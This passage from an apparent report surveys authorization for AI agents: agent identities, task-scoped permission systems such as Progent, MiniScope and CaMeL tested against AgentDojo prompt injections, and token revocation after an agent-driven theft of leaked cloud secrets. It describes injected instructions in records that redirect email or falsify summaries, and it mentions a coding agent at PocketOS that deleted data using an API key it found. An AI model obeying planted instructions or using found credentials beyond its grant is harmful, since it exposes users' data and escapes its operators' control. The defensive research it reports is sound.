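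4. The assistant presents the assertion there. The wiki's authorization server already trusts the identity provider, because the wiki's users sign in through it, and it issues an access token of its own.
5. The assistant uses that token at the wiki.

Maya sees no consent page. The administrators decide once for the whole company, and they can list the connections and stop new tokens in one place. The assertion shows the wiki that her employer approves of the assistant's access, but not that the assistant is well built or that the scopes are narrow. The assistant's vendor still stores working tokens, as Salesloft did.

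The grant works only if both vendors support it and trust the same identity provider. It also helps little if employees can still connect any application themselves. Had Vercel used it for approved tools but left that option available, the employee could still have clicked "Allow All" on the consumer product.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Some commercial products already use these ideas. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, adds identities for AI agents to Entra, its directory and sign-on service for companies. South lists it and a similar product from Okta among the systems that let companies find, approve and audit agents much as they do employees.

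Microsoft groups agents under blueprints, each of which is a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint holds the credentials that all agents of that kind use to obtain tokens, so an individual agent has no password or key of its own to leak. An agent can request a token on behalf of a signed-in user or work in its own name. Each agent has a sponsor, a person who is responsible for it.

Entra enforces its rules mainly when an agent asks for a token. It can refuse a disabled agent, one without the necessary permission, or one that fails the company's access conditions. The service that receives the token then has to check the scope and the rights to each record. Entra does not check what the agent does with a permission. When an agent works in its own name, no user's rights limit it, so the company depends on having set the agent's permission ceiling correctly.

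Entra's rules also don't apply to an agent that bypasses Entra. A coding agent that finds an API key for another company's service, as happened at PocketOS, can use it without requesting a token from Microsoft. The shared blueprint is another risk, since a thief who obtains its credentials could get tokens for every agent made from it. South warns that vendors' agent identity systems are barely compatible with one another, so a company may end up with several partial directories of its agents.

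### Users tire of approving requests

Separate identities and narrow grants mean that someone has to make more decisions. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it will get the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns, changing bids and transferring money. If the analyst had to approve each one, she would soon approve them all without reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. NIST compares it to attacks that send someone sign-in prompts until they accept one. Neither publication measures how quickly people stop reading, but the prompt attacks show that some do.

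One response is to ask users for approval less often. An administrator can set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, which the system enforces automatically. Requests outside the limits go to the user's phone through Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard that lets the agent continue with other work while it waits. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST from a company that sells digital identity software, recommends giving an agent a lasting identity and having software add permissions for each task. A person would see only requests that exceed those permissions, each written so that someone who missed the earlier steps can understand it.

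This reduces the number of prompts but leaves the judgement to whoever writes the limits. An administrator who sets them too wide has in effect clicked "Allow All" for the whole company. *AI Identity* expresses doubt that even CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents. That doubt seems right if CIBA handles routine calls, but less certain if it handles only exceptions.

### Chains break between companies

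The nested token in Maya's example works because one authorization server serves every agent and service. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate there but insufficient when a task crosses companies. In one of the paper's cases, a financial adviser's agent collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. The bank can confirm that the customer authorized the agent, but the credit agency has no reason to accept the bank's token.

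A second draft standard, for identity chaining, extends token exchange to this case. The agent takes a token from one company to a second company, which exchanges it for one of its own and keeps the names of the original user and client. The companies still have to agree beforehand to trust each other's authorization servers. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the holder add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. An agent could give a subcontractor a copy that allows only one kind of query. But nobody keeps a central list of the copies, so the issuer can't easily cancel them.

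*AI Identity* concludes that no deployed standard verifies delegation through several agents. NIST's decision to start with agents inside one company therefore makes sense, but it postpones the most common case for per-user software, where the assistant, the model and the data belong to different firms.

### The model changes and the identity stays

An employee can keep the same account as her opinions and skills change, but an agent can change much faster. Its vendor may replace the language model overnight, a developer may edit its instructions, and a new tool may give it abilities that nobody considered when approving it. *AI Identity* distinguishes the identities of the trained model, the configured agent, the running program and the delegated grant. A credential for one does not verify the others. For example, two copies of the invoice agent may both have valid certificates even though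 one runs with altered instructions.

South suggests adding the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity, so that a service can adjust the agent's access according to the risk. A company could also include a fingerprint of the agent's instructions. Any edit to them would then create a new identity, which would have no permissions until someone reviewed it. If the instructions changed often, these reviews would take a lot of work, and teams would be tempted to approve every edit automatically.

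A fingerprint would also miss the changes that matter most in an attack. In EchoLeak, the hostile text would have arrived in an email while the assistant was working, leaving its model and standing instructions unchanged. A language model can also respond differently to the same input, so an unchanged agent may still behave differently from one run to the next.

### A correct identity and a wrong action

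*Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, another response to NIST, points out that an agent can authenticate perfectly, stay within its delegated rights, log everything and still cause serious harm. The PocketOS deletion came close to this, and a separate identity would only have made it easier to see afterwards that an agent was responsible. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* relays a warning from six national cybersecurity agencies that when an agent with too many rights is tricked, it acts under a trusted identity and leaves logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

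Defenders of agent identity can reply that they never claimed it would give agents good judgement. A separate identity lets a service tell an agent from its user, which the service must do to enforce a limit on the agent's rights, such as the one Snowflake offers. Biometric Update reports that NIST also treats identity as one measure among several, and that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege and fixed access rules.

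The response to NIST proposes that an agent's identity include a certificate of safe behaviour, which services would check before granting access. Such a certificate could keep out badly tested agents, but it would report only how an agent behaved in past tests, so the invoice system could not use it to determine whether Maya wants this particular invoice paid. Of the three sets in the intersection, only the task's grant contains information about what she asked for. Zuplo cites figures from the security vendor Kiteworks in which 63% of organizations could not limit their agents to a stated purpose.

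## Permissions cut to the task: what the experiments found

The grant for the task is the hardest to write of the three sets of rights that limit an agent. Someone has to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permitted operations, usually before the agent knows which ones it will need.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarize the approved supplier records for the third quarter and email the summary to Lena Ortiz, the company's outside auditor. The assistant chooses the steps. It might read the approved records and write the summary itself, or it might fetch every supplier record, including drafts, and upload them to a hosted analysis service. Zhou and Zhang compare two such plans in their survey.

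| Right | Summary written locally | Summary from a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | needed | needed |
| Read all other supplier records | not needed | needed |
| Upload records to another company | not needed | needed |
| Look up Lena's address | needed | needed |
| Email the summary to Lena | needed | needed |

The hosted plan needs every right in its column. A program that finds the smallest set of permissions for that plan will therefore still let the assistant upload unapproved drafts. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. If Π is the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the rights that a plan π requires, and G the current grant, the agent should look for a plan in Π with

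A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for a larger grant only if it finds none. Some plans have no natural order, for example when one needs sensitive local files and another sends data to an outside service. The system can then only show someone the trade-off.

Widely used agent frameworks check much less than this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of these frameworks, found that they limit which tools an agent has but do not by default authorize each call. Under such a framework, Maya's assistant either has the email tool or lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists finer checks, including whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or file the call names, how much data goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. The research systems Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL each enforce some of these.

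### The AgentDojo test set

Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, a 2024 test set that simulates an agent's working environment. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. Each task comes with a reference solution and a check on the final state, for example whether the rent payment now has the right amount. The test set also plants prompt injections in the files, messages and web pages that the agent reads. Each injection is meant to make the agent do something for the attacker, such as send them money.

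Researchers usually report utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. Both depend on the agent's model as well as the defence, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Progent: a rule for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the call's arguments. Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. For Maya's report, the first policy might be, in simplified notation:

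```
allow find_contact  when name == "Lena Ortiz"
allow read_records  when folder == "approved/2026-q3"
allow send_email    when to matches any address
```

The policy then changes as the assistant works.

1. The assistant looks up Lena. The policy model now knows her address and proposes to allow email only to `lena@ortiz-audit.example`.
2. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one does not, so Progent applies the change automatically.
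3. The assistant reads the records. One of them contains a hidden instruction to send everything to a second address. If the instruction also misleads the policy model, the model proposes a rule for that address.
4. The solver now finds a call that only the new policy allows. Progent treats the change as an expansion, which takes effect only after approval.
5. If nobody approves it, the assistant's attempt to email the second address matches no rule. Progent refuses the call and tells the assistant why, so that it can go on with the report.

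If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). A misled model can therefore propose more rights but cannot grant them. However, this check only stops automatic updates from adding to the first policy's permissions, and the first policy above lets the assistant email anyone. If the assistant had read the records before it looked up Lena, the hidden instruction would have worked.

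Progent relies on an honest user request, a sensible first policy and a trustworthy approver for any expansions, but it does not require the agent's model to be trustworthy. A company can also set fixed rules for all tasks, which no task policy can loosen.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. They varied how Progent handled policy changes.

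| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Policy changes, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Approving everything, as a careless user might, still beat the fixed policy, probably because the updates also narrowed many rules. Only 6% of updates expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have had few to read. The 0% figure is the least realistic because the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but genuine hotel, because Progent is not meant to stop such persuasion.

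The share of completed tasks reportedly stayed the same, with at most a marginal loss for some agent models. On a second test set, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

The team also tested the defence against attackers who know how it works. They wrote injections instructing the policy model to allow all tools or to add the rights the attack needed, and used an automated program to search for injections that worked. Even when every expansion of permissions was approved, attack success rose only slightly. The developers ran these attacks themselves, and an outsider who spent three months on it, as researchers did on EchoLeak, might find something they missed.

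### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the scopes that services already offer. It uses each service's public documentation to list the operations each scope permits, and treats one scope as broader than another if it permits everything the other does. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope calculates the narrowest set of scopes that covers every step.

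For Maya's report, the assistant has to list the records and open them. Suppose the file service offers these invented scopes.

| Scope | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `files.list` | list, show details | 2 |
| `files.content` | open, export, read comments | 3 |
| `files.read` | list, show details, open, export | 4 |
| `files.all` | all of the above, edit, delete, share | 8 |

The cost is the number of operations a scope permits. Picking the cheapest scope for each operation would give `files.list` and `files.content`, at a total of 5. The single scope `files.read` covers both operations for 4. To find such solutions reliably, MiniScope solves an integer program:

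minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), where each x(v) is 0 or 1,

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each operation in the plan. The calculation matters because scopes overlap a great deal. In Google Calendar, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 operations.

MiniScope then asks Maya to approve `files.read` and the mail service's `mail.send`. She can allow each scope once, for the session or always. The assistant receives only a session token, and MiniScope checks each call and adds the real credential, as a credential broker would. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant try to delete a record, the new plan needs a broader scope, so Maya sees an unexpected request.

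The approved scopes are still much wider than her task, since `mail.send` covers every address. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope gives no protection against an attack that stays inside a granted scope, for example by changing the recipient. Their formal definition of security requires only that the current permissions cover every executed call.

The cost measure has a weakness too, since it counts operations and ignores how much data they can reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events on public calendars permits more operations than the general scope for reading events. MiniScope therefore ranks the public scope as broader, although it exposes less private information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises a related problem, that two different sets of permissions can both be minimal and sufficient. It points out that Zhu and colleagues do not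 discuss whether their optimum is unique. A user might accept one minimal set and reject another, but the solver shows her only one.

It is clearer in MiniScope than in Progent who sets the limits. The services define the scopes, the solver chooses among them and the user approves the choice. MiniScope's security depends on accurate documentation, services that behave as documented and sensible decisions by users, but it doesn't depend on trusting a language model.

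The evaluation of MiniScope measured permissions, delay and the burden on users, but not attack success. The researchers had a model invent requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. On tasks that spanned several services, an agent took 4.91 seconds without MiniScope and 5.23 seconds with it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. These users were fixed rules or a language model, so the figures cannot show whether real people would keep reading the confirmation prompts.

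Zhu and colleagues also used the solver on existing products. They compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with those the offered tools needed, and found six cases of excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, advertised read-only functions but requested permission to change and delete mail. The comparison dates from late 2025, and the vendors may have changed these settings since.

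### CaMeL: following each value

Progent and MiniScope decide whether a call may run. CaMeL also tracks the origin of the data in the call and where that data may go, a method called information-flow control. Before the assistant reads any record, a planning model turns Maya's request into a short program. It might look like this:

```python
contact = find_contact("Lena Ortiz")
records = read_records("approved/2026-q3")
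summary = ask_reader("Summarize these records", records)
send_email(to=contact.email, body=summary)
```

The function `ask_reader` stands for a second model, which processes the records and returns text. An interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches labels to every value. For this program they could be:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `contact` | Company directory | Staff |
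| `records` | File server, with text written by suppliers | Purchasing staff and the auditor |
| `summary` | Derived from `records` | Purchasing staff and the auditor |

Before the last line sends the email, the interpreter checks that the recipient's address came from a trusted source and that the recipient is permitted to read the message. Lena meets both conditions. A hidden instruction in a record can reach the second model, but the program has no line that emails anyone else, and nothing in the records can add one.

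The planning model writes the program, while developers write the rules and choose the labels for each type of data. The system has to trust the user's request, the interpreter and the labels. If the file server wrongly lists everyone as a permitted reader, the check on `summary` achieves nothing.

Fides, another system that Zhou and Zhang survey, also tracks labels for the confidentiality and trustworthiness of data. Such systems need a controlled way to make exceptions. If the file server listed only purchasing staff as readers, someone with the authority to release the records would have to approve the email to Lena. Researchers call this kind of approval declassification. Endorsement is the corresponding exception for trust, as when a reviewer permits the program to use an address from a supplier's record.

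These systems stop different things. Suppose Progent has narrowed the email rule to Lena, and the assistant then reads a record for Maya in which one supplier has hidden an instruction.

| Hidden instruction | Progent | MiniScope | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the other suppliers' records | Refuses the call unless someone approves a new rule | Asks Maya for a broader scope | No such step in the program |
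| Send a copy to another address | Refuses the call unless someone approves a new rule | Allows it | No such step in the program |
| State falsely that this supplier has no debts | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

In the last row, the assistant makes exactly the calls Maya wanted, but Lena still receives a false report. No limit on permissions can prevent this, because the supplier's text is legitimately part of the summary.

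### Counting what remains possible

An attack success rate covers only the runs that researchers tried. If a defence would have allowed an email to the attacker but the agent ignored the injection, the test still counts a success for the defence. This matters more as models get better at resisting injections. In Progent's evaluation, 6.8% of attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without any defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent, a much smaller gap than with GPT-4o. A future test might record almost no successful attacks in either case, although the agent could still have permissions that a better injection would exploit.

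Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that a test should also count the unauthorized effects that a defence leaves possible. They want tests to accept several correct plans for one task. Tests should also change grants, delay responses and introduce concurrent requests, because an ordinary successful run doesn't show how a system handles these conditions. A separate measure should count permitted plans that the defence wrongly rejects.

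Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, had already built part of such a test on top of AgentDojo. They stopped each reference solution at every step and tested the defence on calls that the agent had not made. Some of these calls were necessary and others were not, such as reading an unrelated file or paying an attacker. This gave 10,471 test cases from 3,551 different calls.

The main score, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows, weighted by how much harm they could do. A needless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 27. Suppose a test includes three unnecessary calls during Maya's report: reading the wrong folder (1), irreversibly deleting one of her own files (9) and emailing the records to a stranger (27). A defence that allows only the read scores 1/37, or about 3%. One that allows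 only the email scores 27/37, or 73%. Without the weights, both would score a third. A second score, sufficiency, is the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. It is needed because a defence that refuses everything has no leakage.

Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, four of them with both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 making the decisions or writing the policies. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice, which raises it to 1,200. The researchers also tried the same update with wrong amounts.

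| Defence | 1,200 | 12,000, as text | 0 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, both models | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| CaMeL, both models | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| AC4A, Sonnet 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| AC4A, Haiku 4.5 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Permission Assistant, both models | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, Sonnet 5 | allowed | not tested | refused | refused |

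AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once for each task, and Permission Assistant has a model judge each call against the user's request. Auto mode is a commercial feature of Anthropic's coding tool that decides without asking the user. Progent's policy evidently did not tie the amount to the notice. CaMeL refused even the right amount, probably because it came from a file that an attacker could have written. That refusal is defensible for security reasons, but it leaves the rent at the wrong amount.

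This single task illustrates the method but does not rank the defences. Over all 97 tasks, two of the five defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the one with tighter permissions completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks. Narrow permissions therefore do not have to reduce useful work, and the usual two figures do not measure how many unnecessary rights a defence leaves open.

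AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels behind the scores, and the rest come from the researchers' own construction rules. Leakage also changed when the team switched the deciding model, and even when it repeated the same questions. Sharma is a co-author of AC4A, so he was testing his own system among others, though the rent example counts against it. The results don't contradict the 1.0% in Progent's own evaluation, which counted attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o, whereas these tests count calls that a defence would have allowed.

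### When a model writes the policy

Progent, CaMeL and AC4A all depend on a model to write down what the task allows, and models make mistakes at this even when nobody attacks them. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and the complete list of scopes, and asked for the smallest set that would cover the plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, in 20% to 34%. The models did worst when a service had many overlapping scopes or the task involved several services. For requests across several services, the scopes GPT-5 chose permitted 1.12 times as many operations as necessary on average, and those Qwen chose permitted 2.19 times as many.

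A scope solver avoids this error, but it can't limit an agent to one recipient or folder on the many services that have no scope for either. Someone still has to read "send it to Lena" and write her address into a rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that splitting a request into precise grants can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader grant than the user intended.

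Setting an agent's permissions before it reads untrusted content limits the damage from manipulation. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which is designed for coding agents that hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Before any repository text or tool output is available, CapScope asks for a prediction of the rights the task will need. The host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. When the main agent delegates work, it proposes a grant for the sub-agent, which must fall within that ceiling. A hostile comment in the code can still mislead a sub-agent, but it can't change the ceiling, because the prediction was made before the comment was available.

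Setting the permission limit in advance also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. If Maya had written "send the summary to whoever signed the audit letter", nobody could have put an address in the rule before the assistant read the letter. The limit would have had to allow email to anyone, or the assistant could not have finished the task. Progent allows permissions to be expanded later with approval, which moves the weak point from the model to the person who approves the expansion.

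Even when a policy is correct, the token the system obtains can permit more than the policy allows. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the user approves sending one summary to one person, and the system records this accurately but then obtains a token that permits sending mail to anyone. Every call then has to pass through a checkpoint such as Progent's, as it would with a credential broker.

### What narrow grants cost

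A policy that omits a necessary call stops the task. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools for a task beforehand and removes the rest. This defence completed fewer tasks and let more attacks through than Progent, which sets finer limits. Removing the email tool would prevent Maya's report from reaching Lena, while keeping it would let the assistant email a stranger. A rule that allows email only to Lena would avoid both problems.

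Finer limits can still block legitimate work, as CaMeL did with the rent. Its strictness does the most harm when the user deliberately leaves a decision to a document, as in many office tasks, such as paying the amount on an invoice or answering the questions in an email. Shi and colleagues, whose system Progent competes with CaMeL, say that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can be added between an existing agent and its tools. The rent example is consistent with their claim that agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL.

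Better planning could recover some of the lost work. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, a system that gives the planner the policies and data labels in advance, so the planner can look for a permitted way to do the task and ask for approval less often. In Maya's case, a planner given the ban on uploads in advance would write the summary locally from the start.

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions and code, and its permissions can also be cut after it is published. *SkillScope* (2026) identifies actions in skills that exceed what the user's task requires. Among 68,312 published skills, its method confirmed 6,590 with excessive rights, just under 10%. Constraining these skills made the excessive actions occur 88.56% less often, and the paper reports that the skills still did their legitimate work. About one in nine of the excessive actions still occurred, so the method reduces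 them but does not provide a security boundary.

Tests of task-specific permissions rarely measure all of their drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers measure false refusals, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with companies' existing access systems and the quality of the audit record, as well as the attacks prevented. AgentDojo's utility score covers only part of this list, because a task can count as complete even if the user had to answer a dozen prompts.

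### Allowed calls that combine

Rules that check each call separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Maya's assistant is allowed to read supplier records and to email Lena, and the Progent policy doesn't limit what the email contains. A hidden instruction could therefore make the assistant email her the full records, including bank details that an auditor doesn't need, without either call breaking a rule.

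*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds forbidden combinations to the grant. Its scope has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X), for the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and for pairs of actions that may not occur together. When one agent delegates to another, the two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts follow the intersection rule, but the list of forbidden pairs never shrinks, because the new scope keeps the prohibitions of both scopes it combines. A sub-agent therefore cannot escape a ban on, say, reading personnel files and posting to a website in the same session.

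Maya's report is difficult for this method because the task requires the dangerous combination of reading confidential records and sending something outside the company. Forbidding that combination would block the report, but permitting it would allow the assistant to send the bank details. The system would need narrower types of action, such as "send summary" and "send record", and a reliable way to tell them apart. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that its guarantees hold only at the level of detail of the defined actions.

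Information-flow control handles the case better in principle. If the bank details have their own label with no outside readers, CaMeL's interpreter can refuse any message derived from them, however many steps lie in between. But a summary written from whole records would inherit that label too, so Lena would receive nothing unless the program removed the bank details before the second model saw the records or a person approved the release. Whether the report can go out safely depends on how the developer divides the records into fields and labels them.

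Limits on quantity also fail when the system checks them one agent at a time. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes one purchase. The main agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Both stay within their grants, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep one shared record for the whole task and reserve the purchase for one agent before that agent places the order. The system needs the same record when an agent retries after a lost response, because the original order may already have gone through.

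## How fast access can be withdrawn

On 5 November 2026 Microsoft described an attack in which an AI agent took about five minutes to get from a search of public source code to a company's cloud secrets. The agent searched GitHub and found a client secret, which an application uses to prove its identity to the server that issues its tokens. It then signed in to Entra as that application and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using agents this way to get into the companies that own the applications.

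The agent also recovered quickly from mistakes. Some of its requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong interface version, and it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later, according to GitGuardian's article in Help Net Security, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes is one observed case and not an average. In an alert a few days later, the FBI reported that some other intrusions with similar tools went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

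On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. Compared with human attackers who lack such tools, AI agents work faster, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. The NCSC relies on incidents that organizations report, so some of the rise may come from greater attention to AI. But its example of a forgotten key that an attacker can now find in minutes closely matches Microsoft's case.

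### The exposure time as a sum

The time for which an attacker can use a stolen credential has three parts:

E = D + C + R

D is the time until someone detects the misuse, C is the time needed to decide on revocation and carry it out, and R is the time the token keeps working afterwards. A revoked token can keep working because many access tokens are self-contained. The service checks the signature and expiry time without asking the issuer, so it accepts a revoked token until the token expires.

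For a token that lasts an hour, R can be as long as 60 minutes. This happens when a thief who has the client secret or a refresh token obtains a new access token just before the revocation. A thief who copied only one access token can use it only until it expires.

The table compares three kinds of token, first when software detects and revokes within two minutes, then when a team needs half an hour. The last two columns show how long defenders can spend on detection and decision and still end the access before the attacker reaches the data.

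| Token | Longest R | E if D + C is 2 minutes | E if D + C is 30 minutes | Time for D + C in a five-minute attack | Time for D + C in a three-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts one hour | 60 min | 62 min | 90 min | none | 120 min |
| Lasts five minutes | 5 min | 7 min | 35 min | none | 175 min |
| Checked on every request | about 0 | 2 min | 30 min | under 5 min | 180 min |

In the worst case, the five-minute attack might be stopped only if the service checks the token on every request and software makes the decision to withdraw access. The chance is smaller than the table suggests, because the five minutes include the agent's search on GitHub, which the company could not see. Its own logs could contain no sign of the attack before the sign-in. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging every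 alert within five minutes, yet the data may be gone by the time an analyst starts to investigate.

In slower attacks, the lifetime of the token matters much less than how quickly the theft is detected. The Drift attacker had twelve days, or 288 hours, between the first known theft and the revocation, so a one-hour token would have added at most one more hour. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions an intrusion "at Barracuda", a security company, that began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The paper doesn't make clear whether Barracuda was the victim or the investigator, so the case is weak evidence of how long detection usually takes.

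### Finding the secret before the attacker does

The sum counts from the attacker's first use of a credential, but an attacker can use a leaked secret from the day someone publishes it. If the company finds and cancels the secret before an attacker finds it, the exposure is zero. GitHub scans public repositories for secrets for free, including their full history and all branches, and alerts the owner.

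Deleting a secret from the code does little to withdraw access, because git keeps every earlier version of a file. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave it to an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework that attackers also use. The agent had no special tool for finding secrets, and some of the prompts asked only for a general assessment. In every run in which the agent investigated, it started searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials. One of the eight was an Amazon cloud key that the next commit had removed. The model then refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only the search. Anyone can repeat this search with ordinary git commands.

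Microsoft recommends managed identities for applications that run on its cloud. These are a form of workload identity that leaves no client secret in the code to leak. Other applications still need a stored secret, and Microsoft advises limiting how long it lasts.

Companies can also plant false credentials, known as honeytokens, where no legitimate user would look. The NCSC recommends them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Anyone who tries one is almost certainly an intruder, so software can respond without waiting for a person, which cuts both D and C. An agent that collects every credential in a repository is more likely to pick up the decoy than a careful human thief, but the warning comes too late if it tries the real key first.

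The NCSC also advises limiting how many requests each API token and session may make. This would slow a bulk export like the one at Cloudflare. It helps less with a vault, where a few requests may be enough to copy the most valuable secrets.

### Four mechanisms and their costs

A company can withdraw access faster by giving tokens shorter lifetimes, cancelling them at the issuer, having the service check with the issuer that they are still valid, or having the issuer notify the service when they are cancelled.

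**Expiry** is the simplest method, since the service only has to check the token's expiry time against a clock. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If a thousand agents each work eight hours a day, one-hour tokens require about 8,000 renewals a day and five-minute tokens about 96,000. If the issuer fails, agents with five-minute tokens lose access within minutes. *Least Privilege in AI Agents and Agentic Identity*, a post from Permit.io, argues that a short-lived credential in a compromised agent is still a live credential with "a countdown timer". Permit.io sells a credential broker, which can refuse an agent's next request once the company using it has noticed the problem.

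**The OAuth revocation endpoint**, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardized in 2013 as RFC 7009, is a web address at the authorization server where an application can cancel a token. The application sends the token and identifies itself, and the server checks that it issued the token to that application. Under the standard, servers must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. A server that can revoke both should, after revoking a refresh token, also revoke the access tokens from the same grant.

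Cancelling a token at the issuer takes one request, and a well-designed assistant can send it as soon as a task ends, so that no standing access remains. But the standard leaves it to the application to send the request. A customer whose vendor has lost control of its tokens has to use the service's administration pages instead, as Google Workspace administrators could for Context.ai. Cancellation at the issuer also has no effect on a service that checks self-contained tokens without contacting the issuer.

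**Token introspection**, RFC 7662 from 2015, closes that gap. The service sends each token it receives to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active and usually adds its scope and expiry time. R falls to almost nothing, but every request to a service now requires another to the authorization server. If each of the thousand agents makes 2,000 requests a day, that server handles two million checks a day instead of 96,000 renewals. If it fails, all work stops. It also receives information about when and where each agent uses its token. Services often store the reply briefly to reduce the load. If they keep it for a minute, a revoked token can work for up to a minute.

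**Shared security signals** let one company tell another when something relevant changes, so the receiving service needs no extra requests in normal operation. Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, the sender issues a signed message when, for example, an administrator ends a user's session or someone replaces a password. The receiving service can then refuse the affected tokens before they expire. However, the companies must connect their systems beforehand, and a message may arrive late. The receiver also decides how to respond, so the sender cannot be sure that the access has ended.

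Support was uneven when this standard became final in 2025. Okta and Salesforce offered both OAuth endpoints, Google offered the revocation endpoint, and Microsoft's Entra used its own interfaces instead. Okta could send and receive shared signals, and Google sent related messages about compromised accounts to applications that use its sign-in.

Microsoft applied the idea behind CAEP between Entra and its own services, such as Exchange and SharePoint. Tokens for these services could last up to 28 hours, but the services would refuse them after events such as a password change. Microsoft allowed up to 15 minutes for notice of an event to reach the services, three times as long as the agent in November needed. For applications that sign in under their own identity, as that agent did, the feature covered only requests to Microsoft Graph, so it would not have protected a vault.

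### What revocation misses

Cancelling an access token can leave the credential used to obtain it working. RFC 7009 allows a server to cancel an access token without cancelling the refresh token, so a thief who has both can obtain a new access token. In Microsoft's case, the agent had the application's client secret, so it could have requested new tokens until someone cancelled that secret. An intruder may also have used the access to create other credentials. GitGuardian advises checking the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions after each credential replacement, because these keep working after the original credential stops.

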